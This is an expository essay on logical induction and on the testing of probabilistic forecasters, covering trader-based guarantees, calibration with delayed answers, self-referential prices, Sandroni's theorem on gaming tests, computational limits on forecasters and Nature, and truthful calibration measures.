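Forecaster is now a program that picks a world at random, in the form of a string of bits. Its probability for a claim is the chance that the claim is true in the world it picks. On day *t*, it works as follows:

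1. With probability 1/2^(*t*+3), it outputs random bits, so that every string has some chance.
2. Otherwise, it picks a trader at random, along with a random budget that is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, and so on.
3. It runs the trader, which names a claim about the bits.
4. It picks a world from its own probability distribution, conditional on that claim. If the trader runs out of time, names an impossible claim or might exceed its budget, Forecaster drops the condition.

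Step 4 uses the same distribution that the four steps define, and the oracle guarantees that a consistent one exists. For example, suppose the trader names *B* with probability 0.02 and not-*B* with probability 0.01, and Forecaster drops the condition with the remaining probability, 0.97. If we ignore the random bits, the probability *p* of *B* must satisfy *p* = 0.02 + 0.97*p*, so *p* is 2/3. As with Alice and Bob, the price of *B* is *B*'s share of the backing.

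Naming a claim is equivalent to spending 1 on tickets for it. If *B* has probability 0.25, conditioning on it makes every world in which *B* is true four times as likely. The trader pays 1 and receives 4 if *B* is true or nothing if it is false, the same result as buying four tickets that cost 0.25 each and pay 1 if *B* is true.

No trader that runs within the time limit can exploit these forecasts. Unlike the original traders, these traders can never risk more than 1 in a day. Almost all the traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs stay within that limit, but two of the proofs need new traders. The claim that bounded oracle induction has all the useful properties of logical induction therefore depends on a conjecture that suitable traders exist.

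## What do logical inductors guarantee, and what is missing?

If a polynomial-time program can find a lasting pattern in a forecaster's mistakes, some trader can usually profit from it. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove about fifty theorems on logical inductors. In most of the proofs, they assume that the prices break some guarantee and then describe a trader who would exploit those prices, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. All the guarantees concern the long run.

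### Prices settle and become coherent

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of some sentence instead kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy a ticket whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high. It never holds more than one ticket, which limits its losses. It buys gradually as the price falls from 0.45 to 0.4 and sells gradually as the price rises from 0.55 to 0.6, which keeps its orders continuous. It can never lose more than 0.50 in total, and it gains at least 0.10 from every full swing, whether or not the sentence is true.

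A logical inductor's probabilities converge for any order of theorems that a program can generate. So the adversary in Demski's trolling argument can keep a Bayesian's probability swinging by choosing which theorem to prove next, but can't do this to a logical inductor. A Bayesian is also certain that its probabilities will converge, but only if its prior is fully coherent, and no program can have such a prior for arithmetic.

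The limiting prices are coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain 0.1 a day by buying a ticket every day. Or suppose *A* and *B* can't both be true, but the price of "*A* or *B*" settled 0.1 above the sum of their prices. A trader could then sell a ticket on "*A* or *B*" every day, buy one on each of *A* and *B*, and keep the difference. A Bayesian's probabilities are coherent from the start, but this requires assuming logical omniscience. A logical inductor doesn't need that assumption, but its limiting prices are only limit computable, so no program can compute in general how close today's prices are to them.

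If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell to 0, a trader could exploit it by buying tickets on the sentence at ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The limiting price is also at least some constant times 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. An infinite list of axioms, such as those of standard set theory, also gets a positive limiting probability of all being true, if the axioms are consistent and a program can list them. No computable prior can give the theorems of arithmetic a positive probability of all being true, which is why trolling works against such priors.

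Forecaster can't also satisfy the Gaifman condition. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price on day *n* of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a limit below 1, because the axioms can't prove it.

### Believing theorems before their proofs appear

Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve for provable sentences, because a program could give every sentence a probability of 0 until its proof appears and 1 afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it more important that a logical inductor assigns good probabilities long before the proofs appear.

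Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this for all inputs at once. Let the *n*-th sentence say that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*. Each sentence is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the proof might not appear until day 10^*n*. By the theorem, the price of the *n*-th sentence on day *n* still tends to 1. If this price kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy one ticket, wait for the proof, and then look for the next sentence priced below 0.9. The trader would never have more than 1 at risk and would gain at least 0.1 on every purchase.

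The theorem applies to any list of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proving them. They compare the logical inductor to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Ramanujan's later results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

Forecaster also learns how sentences are related. In the example, exactly one of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" is true for each input. If the three prices kept adding up to 1.1 or more, a trader could sell one ticket on each, collect at least 1.1, and later pay out 1. So the sum tends to 1, even if Forecaster cannot predict which number the program will print. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, their prices eventually add up to about 3.

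An omniscient Bayesian would be certain of all these sentences on the first day. A Bayesian who isn't omniscient could treat them as unexplained observations and learn the pattern from past cases, but only if its prior gave positive probability to the pattern always holding, which is a form of realizability. To learn the pattern, a logical inductor needs only some trader on its list that would profit from it, and the list includes every polynomial-time trader.

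The theorems also cover programs that may run forever. If a polynomial-time program lists programs that all halt, the price on day *n* of "the *n*-th program halts" tends to 1. If the listed programs all run forever, the price on day *n* of "the *n*-th program halts within *f*(*n*) steps" tends to 0 for every computable *f*. If the axioms can't prove that a particular program runs forever, the price of "it halts" does not tend to 0. These results don't solve the halting problem, because Forecaster can't tell when its prices have become reliable.

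### Calibration when answers come late

A weather forecaster sees today's weather before forecasting tomorrow's. A forecaster of mathematics may have to price a million sentences before the first proof appears. Logical inductors are therefore calibrated only under certain conditions. For prices between 0.79 and 0.81, for example, these are:

- A polynomial-time program lists the sentences, and the axioms prove or refute each of them.
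- The price of the *n*-th sentence on day *n* falls in this range often enough that the total weight of these cases is infinite. As in smooth calibration, prices near the edges of the range count for less.
- The weighted frequency of true sentences among these cases settles on some value.

If the frequency settles on a value, that value must lie between 0.79 and 0.81. If it never settles, the theorem guarantees only that it comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

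To see why, suppose that only 70% of the sentences priced near 0.8 were true. A trader could sell a thousandth of a ticket on each of the next thousand such sentences, wait for all the proofs, and gain about 0.1. It could then repeat this with longer and longer runs, so that the share of true sentences in each run was close to 70%. This strategy isn't safe if that share keeps changing.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example where reasonable forecasts look badly calibrated. The sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block say that the same very distant digit of pi is even. A forecaster who can't calculate the digits should give each sentence a probability of about 0.5. If the blocks happen to alternate between true and false, starting with true, about 91% of the sentences so far are true after the fifth block and 9% after the sixth. The forecasts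 look badly calibrated at both points, although nobody with the same computing power could have done better.

The average error does tend to zero, whether or not the frequency converges, if the test uses only sentences far enough apart that a program can decide each one in roughly the time before the next is due. The strategy Vovk and colleagues use to enforce calibration helps explain this condition. Their bettor stakes a small fraction of current capital in every round, so a program using the strategy must know how its earlier bets turned out.

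Dawid's theorem allows any rule for selecting test days in advance, even one that no program can carry out. But it assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, and it shows only that the Bayesian's own prior assigns probability 0 to miscalibration. The theorems about logical inductors concern the actual truth of the sentences and don't assume realizability, but they cover only tests that efficient traders can use, with weights that change gradually.

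### Digits that look random

The Ackermann function grows so fast that its value at (4, 4) has too many digits to write out in the observable universe, but the sentence "the digit of pi at position Ack(*n*, *n*) is 7" is easy to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability a logical inductor assigns to this sentence on day *n* tends to 0.1 if the digits look random to efficient traders. The digits look random in this sense if the frequency of 7s tends to 10% however an efficient trader selects or weights the sentences, even if its choices depend on the inductor's probabilities.

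If the price kept falling below 0.08, a trader could buy tickets whenever it was below 0.09. About a tenth of the tickets would pay, so the trader would gain at least 0.01 per ticket on average. To limit its risk, it would keep its unsettled holdings to at most one ticket in total and use its available time to check which sentences already have proofs.

Nobody has proved that these digits look random in this sense, so the theorem implies only that either the price tends to 0.1 or some efficient weighting gives a frequency that doesn't tend to 10%. A weaker condition, which involves only sentences that are far enough apart, covers the blocks in the calibration example. If the digits behind those blocks look random in this weaker sense, the prices tend to 0.5, even though the overall frequency never converges.

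Earlier research on logical uncertainty used a narrower goal, the *Benford test*. The test uses a sequence of numbers that starts with *s*₁ = 3³ = 27 and *s*₂ = 3^27, which is about 7.6 trillion. *s*₃ is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s, and later terms grow even faster. A program passes the test if it runs quickly and its probability for "the first digit of *s*ₙ is 1" tends to log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. This is the usual frequency of leading 1s in numbers spread over many orders of magnitude.

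The right answer here also depends on an assumption, because a quick program might predict the first digit for some of these numbers. The Benford test assumes that for any quick program that selects some of the sentences, the fraction of true ones among the first *m* selected differs from 0.301 by at most a constant times *k*√(log log *m* / *m*), where *k* is the length of the program. Flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.301 would satisfy this bound with probability 1. If the first digits look random to efficient traders, the prices of a logical inductor also tend to 0.301. But the known algorithm is far too slow to count as the quick program that the test requires.

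A Bayesian can get the same 10% for digits of pi by treating them as random draws, but someone has to choose that model, and it contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, which determine every digit. The same logical inductor assigns 0.1 to each possible value of a digit it cannot yet compute, then moves to 0 or 1 once it can compute the digit.

### Prices of claims about prices

For each day *n*, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 0.8. These prices tend to 0.8. If they kept falling below 0.7, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could profit by buying them. Similarly, if prices kept rising above 0.9, a trader could profit by selling the sentences for those days, which would be false. Near 0.8, tiny differences in price determine whether a sentence is true, and traders whose orders change gradually with price can't exploit differences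 that small. The running fraction of sentences that are true comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are in the claim "At ten tomorrow morning, you will be less than 80% confident in this claim." If you become sure the claim is true, it will be false, and if you become sure it is false, it will be true. The only stable response is to have a confidence so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of 80% the scanner will show.

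More ordinary claims about prices cause less trouble. If the price of *A* stays at 0.75, the price of "the price of *A* is between 0.7 and 0.8 today" tends to 1. Only a price very close to either end of the range can leave Forecaster unsure. A coherent Bayesian that knew its own probabilities exactly couldn't give the 0.8 sentence any consistent probability. If it gave the sentence 0.6, it would know that the sentence was true and would have to give it 1, which would make the sentence false. Kusum's predictor avoids this contradiction by using random answers from an uncomputable oracle. A logical inductor is computable and avoids it because traders' orders are continuous.

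A logical inductor's current price for a sentence also comes to equal the price that Forecaster expects to give it on a later day. If it didn't, a trader could profit just as the bookie does when using a certificate against a radical probabilist. The trader can build the certificate from tickets on claims such as "the later price of *A* will exceed 0.3".

A related theorem guarantees, roughly, that if Forecaster supposes its later price for *A* will be above 0.95, its price for *A* today on that supposition is at least about 0.95. The theorem uses a gradual threshold because some sentences refer to their own price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its price next year is below 0.5. If Forecaster supposes that price will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so Forecaster should give it a probability near 0. If Forecaster supposes only that the price will be very close to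 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of about 0.5.

A Bayesian trusts its future beliefs exactly if it knows that it will update by Bayes' rule and learn only from observations. A logical inductor trusts its own future beliefs only approximately, but this trust also covers changes that result from thinking longer, the kind of change Demski wanted radical probabilism to allow.

### Credit for speed, but not for old evidence

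The *n*-th Catalan number is the number of ways to put brackets around a product of *n* + 1 factors. This definition determines every Catalan number, so an omniscient Bayesian has nothing to learn from a formula for them. Mathematicians still value the formula (2*n*)!/(*n*!(*n* + 1)!) because listing the bracketings takes far too long when there are many of them, such as the roughly 3.8 quadrillion for *n* = 30.

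In logical induction, a trader can use the formula to buy tickets on the right answers before anyone has finished counting. It profits only while the prices are worse than its own estimates, so once they reflect the formula, a second trader that discovers it gains nothing. The same applies to approximate rules. For example, the prime number theorem gives the approximate frequency of primes among large numbers. A trader using it can improve prices that don't yet reflect any information about primes, but would lose money by relying on it after the prices reflected better methods.

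This way of giving credit makes it awkward to count old evidence in favor of a new theory. In 1915, a ticket on the known shift in Mercury's perihelion would already have cost about 1, so a trader who had just thought of general relativity couldn't have made any money by "predicting" the shift. Old evidence is easier to handle for a Bayesian who sees their own reasoning as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor. The ideal predictor would have included general relativity from the start, so once the Bayesian thinks of it, they give it the probability it would have earned from all the evidence so far.

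Sam Eisenstat replies that traders can bet in advance on a method of finding hypotheses. Before 1915, a trader could have bet that physicists looking for a simple theory of gravity would eventually find one that explained Mercury's orbit. When they did, the trader would have won money it could then bet on the theory's new predictions. A trader can't run Solomonoff's predictor, but it can similarly bet that the predictor's probabilities will turn out to have been good.

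Eisenstat's reply shows how old evidence can influence prices without giving traders credit for hindsight. That restriction is useful, since someone who claims to have foreseen a stock market move only after it happens deserves no credit. But the reply works only if a trader described the method precisely enough beforehand, so it doesn't cover a good hypothesis from an unexpected source. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the case of old evidence as interesting but unclear.

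### No bound on the wait

None of the theorems says when the prices will become good. For convergence, no program could provide this information for every sentence. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence *S* and whole number *b*, a day after which the price of *S* would always be above 1 − 1/*b* if *S* were a theorem. One could then run two searches at the same time:

1. Look for a proof of *S*.
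2. Look for a number *b* and a day after the calculated one on which the price of *S* is at most 1 − 1/*b*.

If *S* is a theorem, the first search eventually succeeds and the second never does. If *S* is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds. The limiting price of *S* is then below 1, so for some *b* the price eventually stays below 1 − 1/*b*, and the second search succeeds. Together, the two searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem.

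Let *S* say that a certain program halts. If the program halts, running it proves *S*. If the program doesn't halt, *S* is false, so arithmetic can't prove *S*, assuming that arithmetic proves only truths. The searches would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. This argument applies to every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, so a faster algorithm can't provide the missing bound.

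The wait can also be extremely long for simple patterns. In the example with the slow program, suppose the proof of the *n*-th sentence appears on day 10^*n*. A trader who holds one ticket at a time could buy the first sentence on day 1 and collect on day 10. It could then buy the tenth sentence and collect on day 10¹⁰, and its next purchase would pay on day 10^(10¹⁰). If each purchase earned 0.1, the trader would have made 0.3 by then. In the known algorithm, the limit on the tenth trader's gains with a budget of 5 is 98,304, so the trader could make nearly a million such purchases before reaching it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that cleverer traders could exploit such mistakes faster, but they give no useful bound on how long this would take.

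The guarantees don't include a running time for the algorithm either, because that depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. These choices also affect which patterns Forecaster learns first. The constant in the lower bound for undecidable sentences can differ between logical inductors.

A logical inductor's probabilities can be absurd on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its probabilities are changed on finitely many days, so it could give every sentence a probability of 0 on day 23, or for the first trillion days. In another of their examples, "*A* and *B*" has probability 0.12 on day 17 while *B* has probability 0.01. Dividing the two makes the conditional probability of *A* given *B* 1,200%. They cap such values at 100% and prove that the resulting conditional probabilities still form a logical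 inductor for the axioms with *B* added.

A logical inductor also has no way to focus its computation on particular questions, so someone who needs to know by tomorrow whether a certain program is safe to run can't direct it to that question. Garrabrant and colleagues say they don't intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it with Solomonoff's predictor, which has been useful as a theoretical model although no computer can run it.

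### Is there a problem to solve?

Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, wrote favourably about logical induction soon after it appeared. He called it an essentially economic approach and hoped that mathematicians, computer scientists and economists would pay attention to it. In the comments, Matt Leifer objected that logical omniscience was never a real problem, because a rational person need only avoid bets they *believe* are sure to lose. On this view, which is close to Hacking's, mathematicians can bet on an unproved theorem without a new theory of probability.

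Leifer extends this to the laws of probability. Someone who believes that the next car can't be both red and green should add the two probabilities to get the probability that it is red or green, but might then see a red car with green stripes. He concludes that logical induction only identifies conditions under which people would apply inductive reasoning to mathematics, and doesn't show that everyone must reason that way.

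Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that Leifer's rule is too weak because it only penalises people for contradicting what they already know, which gives them no reason to find out more. He also argued that mathematics provides an objective standard, because whether a sentence is provable doesn't depend on anyone's prior. He granted that the logical induction criterion doesn't seem particularly Bayesian.

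Leifer's rule is too weak in the same way as Hacking's. The logical induction criterion excludes a forecaster who never works anything out, but it still allows a forecaster to learn nothing for any finite period. It therefore doesn't determine how much a mathematician should find out before placing a particular bet.

### Where the laws of probability come from

Demski objects in *Market Logic I* that logical induction assumes classical logic from the start. This objection narrows what the coherence theorem shows. The limiting prices obey classical probability only because the market allows bets on all combinations of sentences built with "and", "or" and "not". An earlier draft of logical induction achieved the same result with special exchange rules, such as one that let a trader exchange a ticket on *A* and a ticket on not-*A* for 1. If the two tickets cost 0.3 and 0.5, a trader could buy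 both for 0.8 and exchange them for 1, and this buying would push the prices towards a total of 1.

Without such a rule, buying both tickets may not be safe. In Eisenstat's intuitionistic version, the trader can't be sure that either ticket will ever pay, so trading doesn't push the total towards 1. Conditioning on the assumption that "*A* or not-*A*" always holds restores the classical probabilities.

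Demski therefore proposes to start with a market for goods of any kind, with prices between 0 and 1, and ask which logic its trades resemble. Some exchanges are safe whatever the prices are. Someone holding a certificate that pays only if it rains after a cloudy morning should always accept in exchange one that pays whenever it rains, because the new certificate is worth at least as much. This exchange corresponds to the fact that "rain after a cloudy morning" implies "rain". Since no good can be worth more than 1, a guaranteed payment of 1 corresponds to "true".

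Selling a good that one doesn't own resembles negation. The seller must set aside 1 as security, so if the good costs 0.3, the security and the debt together are worth 0.7. Negation works the same way in Łukasiewicz logic, where a claim can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. To find counterparts for "and" and "or", Demski suggests studying financial derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of another good. He only sketches the proposal and doesn't prove which laws the prices in such a market would obey.

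## Can a limit on computation expose a forecaster who knows nothing?

Logical induction protects Forecaster by limiting the traders' computing power. A tester, by contrast, wants to find out whether Forecaster knows anything about the events it forecasts.

A calibration test can't show that a forecaster knows anything about the weather, because a forecaster who randomises in the right way will pass whatever the weather does. A stricter tester could check calibration separately on even days, on days after rain, and on every other selection of days that a program can make. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, report that Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra found a random method that passes all these checks at once in the long run. Using this method doesn't make a forecaster any better at predicting the weather.

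### Sandroni's theorem

*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that the problem isn't specific to calibration. The theorem covers any test that lasts a fixed number of days and then passes or fails Forecaster on the record of forecasts and outcomes. The only other requirement is that an informed forecaster, who states the true probability of rain each day, passes with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the true probabilities are. For any such test, some random forecasting method that uses no knowledge of Nature passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of weather.

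Forecaster can pass a one-day test without knowing anything by giving rain a probability of 0.5. Suppose the test may fail an informed forecaster with probability at most ε = 0.05. If it failed a forecast of 0.5 after rain, it would fail an informed forecaster half the time when the true chance is 0.5. The same holds for a dry day, so the test has to pass this forecast whatever happens. In a ten-day test, forecasting 0.5 every day is no longer safe. The test may fail these forecasts on as many as 51 of the 1,024 possible sequences, and Nature could pick one of the 51, so Forecaster has to randomise.

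The proof uses the minimax theorem again:

1. Forecaster and Nature play a game in which each secretly picks a complete set of probabilities for the weather. Nature draws the weather from its set, and Forecaster takes its forecasts from its own. Forecaster wins if it passes the test.
2. Suppose Nature announced that it would pick its set at random. For example, it might toss a coin to decide whether the chance of rain is 0.9 every day or 0.1 every day. This lottery is itself a set of probabilities for the weather. It gives rain a probability of 0.5 on the first day and, if the first day is wet, 0.82 on the second.
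3. Forecaster could use those probabilities as its forecasts. It would then be an informed forecaster and would pass with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. Forecaster therefore has a good reply to every random strategy of Nature. By Ky Fan's version of the minimax theorem, which covers infinitely many strategies, a single random strategy does as well against all of them.

Keeping the test secret doesn't help expose an ignorant forecaster. Foster and Vohra point out that picking at random among tests that informed forecasters pass is itself a test that informed forecasters pass. *Efficient Testing of Forecasts* (2007) notes that an ignorant forecaster does need to know in advance how many days the test will last.

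*Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives an example with a simple strategy. Forecaster gets a penalty point whenever the forecast is on the wrong side of one half and a credit otherwise, and fails the test if, after many days, penalties exceed credits by more than, say, 5% of the days. Dawid's Nature would give a predictable forecaster a penalty every day. An uninformed forecaster can avoid this by choosing at random between the forecasts ¼ and ¾, with probabilities that balance the past penalties as in Foster's method for calibration. After 10,000 days, penalties exceed credits on average by at most about 141, or 1.4% of the days.

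### Escapes that don't limit computation

Testers can avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. For example, they can drop the fixed length and ask for a complete theory in advance, including the forecasts it would make after weather that never happens. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs such a test, which passes true theories and which no uninformed forecaster can be sure of passing. But *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that whatever test the tester uses, an uninformed forecaster can choose any number of days and almost certainly avoid rejection for that long, which is enough for someone who only has to protect a reputation until retirement.

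A tester can also rule out some Natures from the start. This can block the minimax proof, which needs every lottery over possible Natures to be a possible Nature too. For example, if the tester knows that the chance of rain is either 0.9 every day or 0.1 every day, a forecast of 0.5 reveals ignorance at once, so an uninformed forecaster has to guess between them and is wrong half the time. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto 2021) gives the exact conditions under which such restrictions let a tester tell informed forecasters from uninformed ones.

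Whether a restriction works depends on what it excludes. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, assume that the order of wet and dry days doesn't affect a sequence's probability, and they construct a test that uninformed forecasters can't game under this assumption. But this assumption still allows lotteries over such Natures, so by Olszewski and Sandroni's result, uninformed forecasters can still delay rejection for as long as they like.

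### A forecaster with limited time

Sandroni's proof does not bound the time Forecaster needs to work out its strategy. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2006) asked what happens if that time is limited.

Fortnow and Vohra's first result turns Dawid's Nature into a test. For any forecaster that doesn't randomise, there is a sequence *s* in which each day's weather is whatever that forecaster considered less likely. The forecaster gives each day of *s* a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first ten days a probability of at most 1/1,024. The test fails a forecaster only if the weather is exactly *s* and the forecaster gave *s* a probability below ε. If an informed forecaster gives *s* a probability below ε, that is the true probability of *s*, so the test fails them with probability below ε. But if Nature produces *s*, the original forecaster fails. The test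 has to run the forecaster's program to find *s*, so it takes somewhat longer than the forecaster does. Fortnow and Vohra extend this to a single test that eventually catches every forecaster that runs within a given time limit, and describe the result as unsurprising.

Their second test can be much faster than the forecasters it exposes. It treats the weather as a message, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. In a simplified version, the first 14 days might spell out 8,633 in binary and the next 14 its prime factors, 97 and 89. The test works as follows:

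1. Read the first part of the record as a number and the rest as a list of factors.
2. If the list isn't the correct prime factorization of the number, pass Forecaster.
3. If it is correct, multiply together the probabilities that Forecaster gave to the actual weather on each day of the second part. Pass Forecaster if the product is at least ε, and fail it otherwise.

Someone who says 0.5 every day gives the factors of 8,633 a probability of 1/16,384 and fails. An informed forecaster rarely fails, because each number has only one prime factorization when the largest factor is listed first. The informed forecaster fails only if that factorization appears when its true chance was below ε, and this happens with probability less than ε.

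If an uninformed forecaster could pass this test on every sequence, anyone could use it to factor numbers. They would enter the number as past weather, ask for a forecast, draw the next day's weather with that probability, enter the result, and repeat until the list of factors was complete. With ε = 0.05, each attempt finds the right factors with probability at least 0.05, so 100 attempts succeed more than 99% of the time. Checking the factors is easy, and with some filler days added to the record, the test runs in time proportional to the record's length. But no known program for an ordinary computer can factor numbers in polynomial time, and much of cryptography depends on this.

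A third test makes the uninformed forecaster's task harder. It uses *interactive proofs*, in which a prover with unlimited computing power convinces a verifier with little computing power by answering random questions. For example, suppose the prover claims that *x* + *y* + 2*xy* adds up to 6 over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The verifier asks for a formula in *x* for the sum over *y* alone, and the prover answers 4*x* + 1. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 5, add up to 6. It then picks a random *x*, such as 3, and checks that the formula's value, 13, equals the sum of the original expression at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is 3 + 10. A prover who lied about the total would need a different line to pass the first check. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so a random *x* from a large range would almost certainly expose the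 lie. With 100 variables, the sum has more than 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier needs only about 100 questions.

Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, showed that exchanges like this can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes every problem in NP.

In this third test, the weather spells out a claim, the verifier's questions and the prover's answers. It fails Forecaster only if all of the following are true:

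- The answers would convince the verifier.
- Forecaster gave each question a probability of at most 1/√*q*, where *q* is the number of possible questions.
- Forecaster gave the answers a combined probability of at most 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the claim.

The second condition protects informed forecasters from a Nature that favours the few questions where a false answer would convince the verifier. For every other question, at most one series of answers convinces the verifier. If an informed forecaster gives that series a probability of 1/*n* or less, it rarely occurs. An uninformed forecaster who passes the test must therefore give the right answers a probability above 1/*n*. Answers drawn at random from those forecasts would then convince the verifier about once in *n* attempts, so the forecaster could be used to solve any problem in PSPACE.

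In practice, almost anyone would pass both tests, because real weather doesn't encode factorizations or proofs. But the tests show that no efficient strategy can match Sandroni's forecaster on every efficient test, unless factoring and the problems in PSPACE are easy. Some tests are still easy to pass without knowledge, and Hu and Shmaya note that researchers have found polynomial-time strategies for passing each of the calibration tests.

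### A Nature with limited time

Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *Can theories be tested?*, reached the opposite conclusion by limiting Nature's computing power too. If Nature runs in polynomial time, then for every polynomial-time test that informed forecasters pass, some uninformed polynomial-time forecaster also passes with high probability. They call such a forecaster a charlatan.

The technique, *multiplicative weights*, is a standard way to find good randomized strategies in a game. It repeatedly shifts Nature's mix of programs towards those that make Forecaster fail, and finds a reply to each new mix. Choosing one of these replies at random is almost as good as the minimax strategy.

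| | Forecaster | Test | Nature | Can an uninformed forecaster always pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandroni | Unlimited | Any fixed length | Unlimited | Yes |
| Fortnow and Vohra | Polynomial time | Linear time | Unlimited | No, if factoring is hard |
| Chung and colleagues | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Yes |

The last two results differ in what Nature can do. In the factoring test, Nature may write down any large number followed by its factors. If Nature had to compute each day's chance of rain from the past weather in polynomial time, it would have to factor the number, which would be as hard for Nature as for Forecaster.

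Nature could also, in polynomial time, choose two large primes at random, write down their product, and then reveal the primes. Fortnow and Vohra say that a forecaster who passed their test against this Nature could break many current cryptosystems. If factoring is hard, the theorem of Chung and colleagues can't apply to this Nature and the factoring test together. The theorem must assume, in some form, that someone who knows Nature's program can efficiently work out each day's chance of rain from the past weather. While the primes are secret, even someone who had read the program would have to factor the product to do so.

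Two polynomial-time players can also have very different amounts of time. For every forecaster limited to *n*³ steps, Fortnow and Vohra's first result gives a slightly slower test and a sequence *s* that expose it. The test and the sequence can both still be computed in polynomial time. So the charlatan, like the forecaster who could run all of Nature's million possible programs, needs more time than the Nature it faces.

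*Learning with Simulators* (2026) limits only the time Nature takes to generate its data, so it allows Natures with secrets. The learner uses an approximate simulator of every Nature within a given time limit and runs in time polynomial in that limit. But it also needs an oracle to find a rule that fits the data, and finding such a rule can be hard.

### Tests that someone can write down

Hu and Shmaya compare a test to a contract with no end date between a forecaster and a client. The client may end the contract as soon as the forecaster fails, so there must be a procedure for deciding, on any day, whether the forecaster has failed yet. Hu and Shmaya require only that a program can carry out this procedure, however long it takes.

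They construct a test of this kind that informed forecasters pass with probability at least 1 − ε but that no program can pass against every computable Nature. For each possible forecasting program, numbered *m* = 0, 1, 2, …, the test looks for a finite weather record to which that program would almost certainly give a probability below ε/2^(*m*+1). If that record occurs, the test fails anyone who gave it such a low probability. An informed forecaster fails this check with probability below ε/2^(*m*+1), and these limits add up to ε over all programs.

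Some of the listed programs never halt, and the tester can't tell in general which ones. The test therefore runs each search for a limited number of steps at a time, and fails Forecaster retroactively if a search finds a record that has already occurred. Spreading the work over even more days makes the test run in linear time. Unlike the result about factoring, this one requires no unproved assumption and covers forecasters with any finite amount of computing time. But it gives no useful limit on how long a particular forecaster can go without failing the test.

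This is consistent with Sandroni's theorem, which assumes a fixed number of days. For a fixed length, Forecaster can round all its probabilities to a fine grid, check every strategy on the grid, and find one that passes almost as reliably as the theorem guarantees. This is slow but computable. If the test never ends, Forecaster's first forecast must leave it some way to keep passing forever, and no program can check this in general. Hu and Shmaya prove that with a device that solves the halting problem, an uninformed forecaster could pass every computable test that informed forecasters pass. If the test could use such a device too, Forecaster would need a more powerful one.

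### Calibration measures that penalise honesty

An informed forecaster may also have a reason to hide what it knows. A calibration measure is *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least approximately minimises its expected penalty by stating them. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that the existing measures they examined were far from truthful.

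One of their examples uses blocks of three days. It rains on the first day with probability ½, never on the second, and always on the third. An honest forecaster says ½, 0 and 1. Over 3,000 days, the number of wet first days typically differs from 500 by about 13, so the honest forecaster's total calibration error is about 13.

A strategic forecaster also says ½ on the first day. If it rains, they say ½ again on the second day, knowing it will be dry. If it stays dry, they say 0 on the second day and ½ on the third, knowing it will be wet. Exactly half the days with a forecast of ½ are wet, and every forecast of 0 or 1 is correct, so the calibration error is zero. The strategic forecaster's Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

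This problem affects ordinary forecasting too. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total smooth calibration error is about √*T* after *T* days, while a strategic forecaster can reduce the error to some fixed power of log *T*. Ignoring constants, √*T* is 1,000 after a million days, while the square of the natural logarithm, for example, is about 190.

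The Brier score and other proper scoring rules are truthful, but they don't measure calibration alone. Someone who correctly says 0.5 for a fair coin gets a penalty of 0.25 on every toss. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore propose tossing a coin for each day to decide whether that day counts, and averaging the smooth calibration error over all possible selections of days. A strategic forecaster can no longer reliably cancel one error with another, because only one of them may count. In the example with blocks of three days, the honest and strategic forecasters both score about 9. In general, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant times the lowest possible expected penalty. A forecaster can still keep the new measure to about √*T*, whatever outcomes Nature chooses.

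### Comparing forecasters

A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect when forecasting fair coin tosses, but it is terrible when forecasting rain that predictably falls every other day. Foster and Vohra explain that a tester would have to know how unpredictable the weather is to judge a single forecaster by this score. Comparing two forecasters on the same days avoids this problem.

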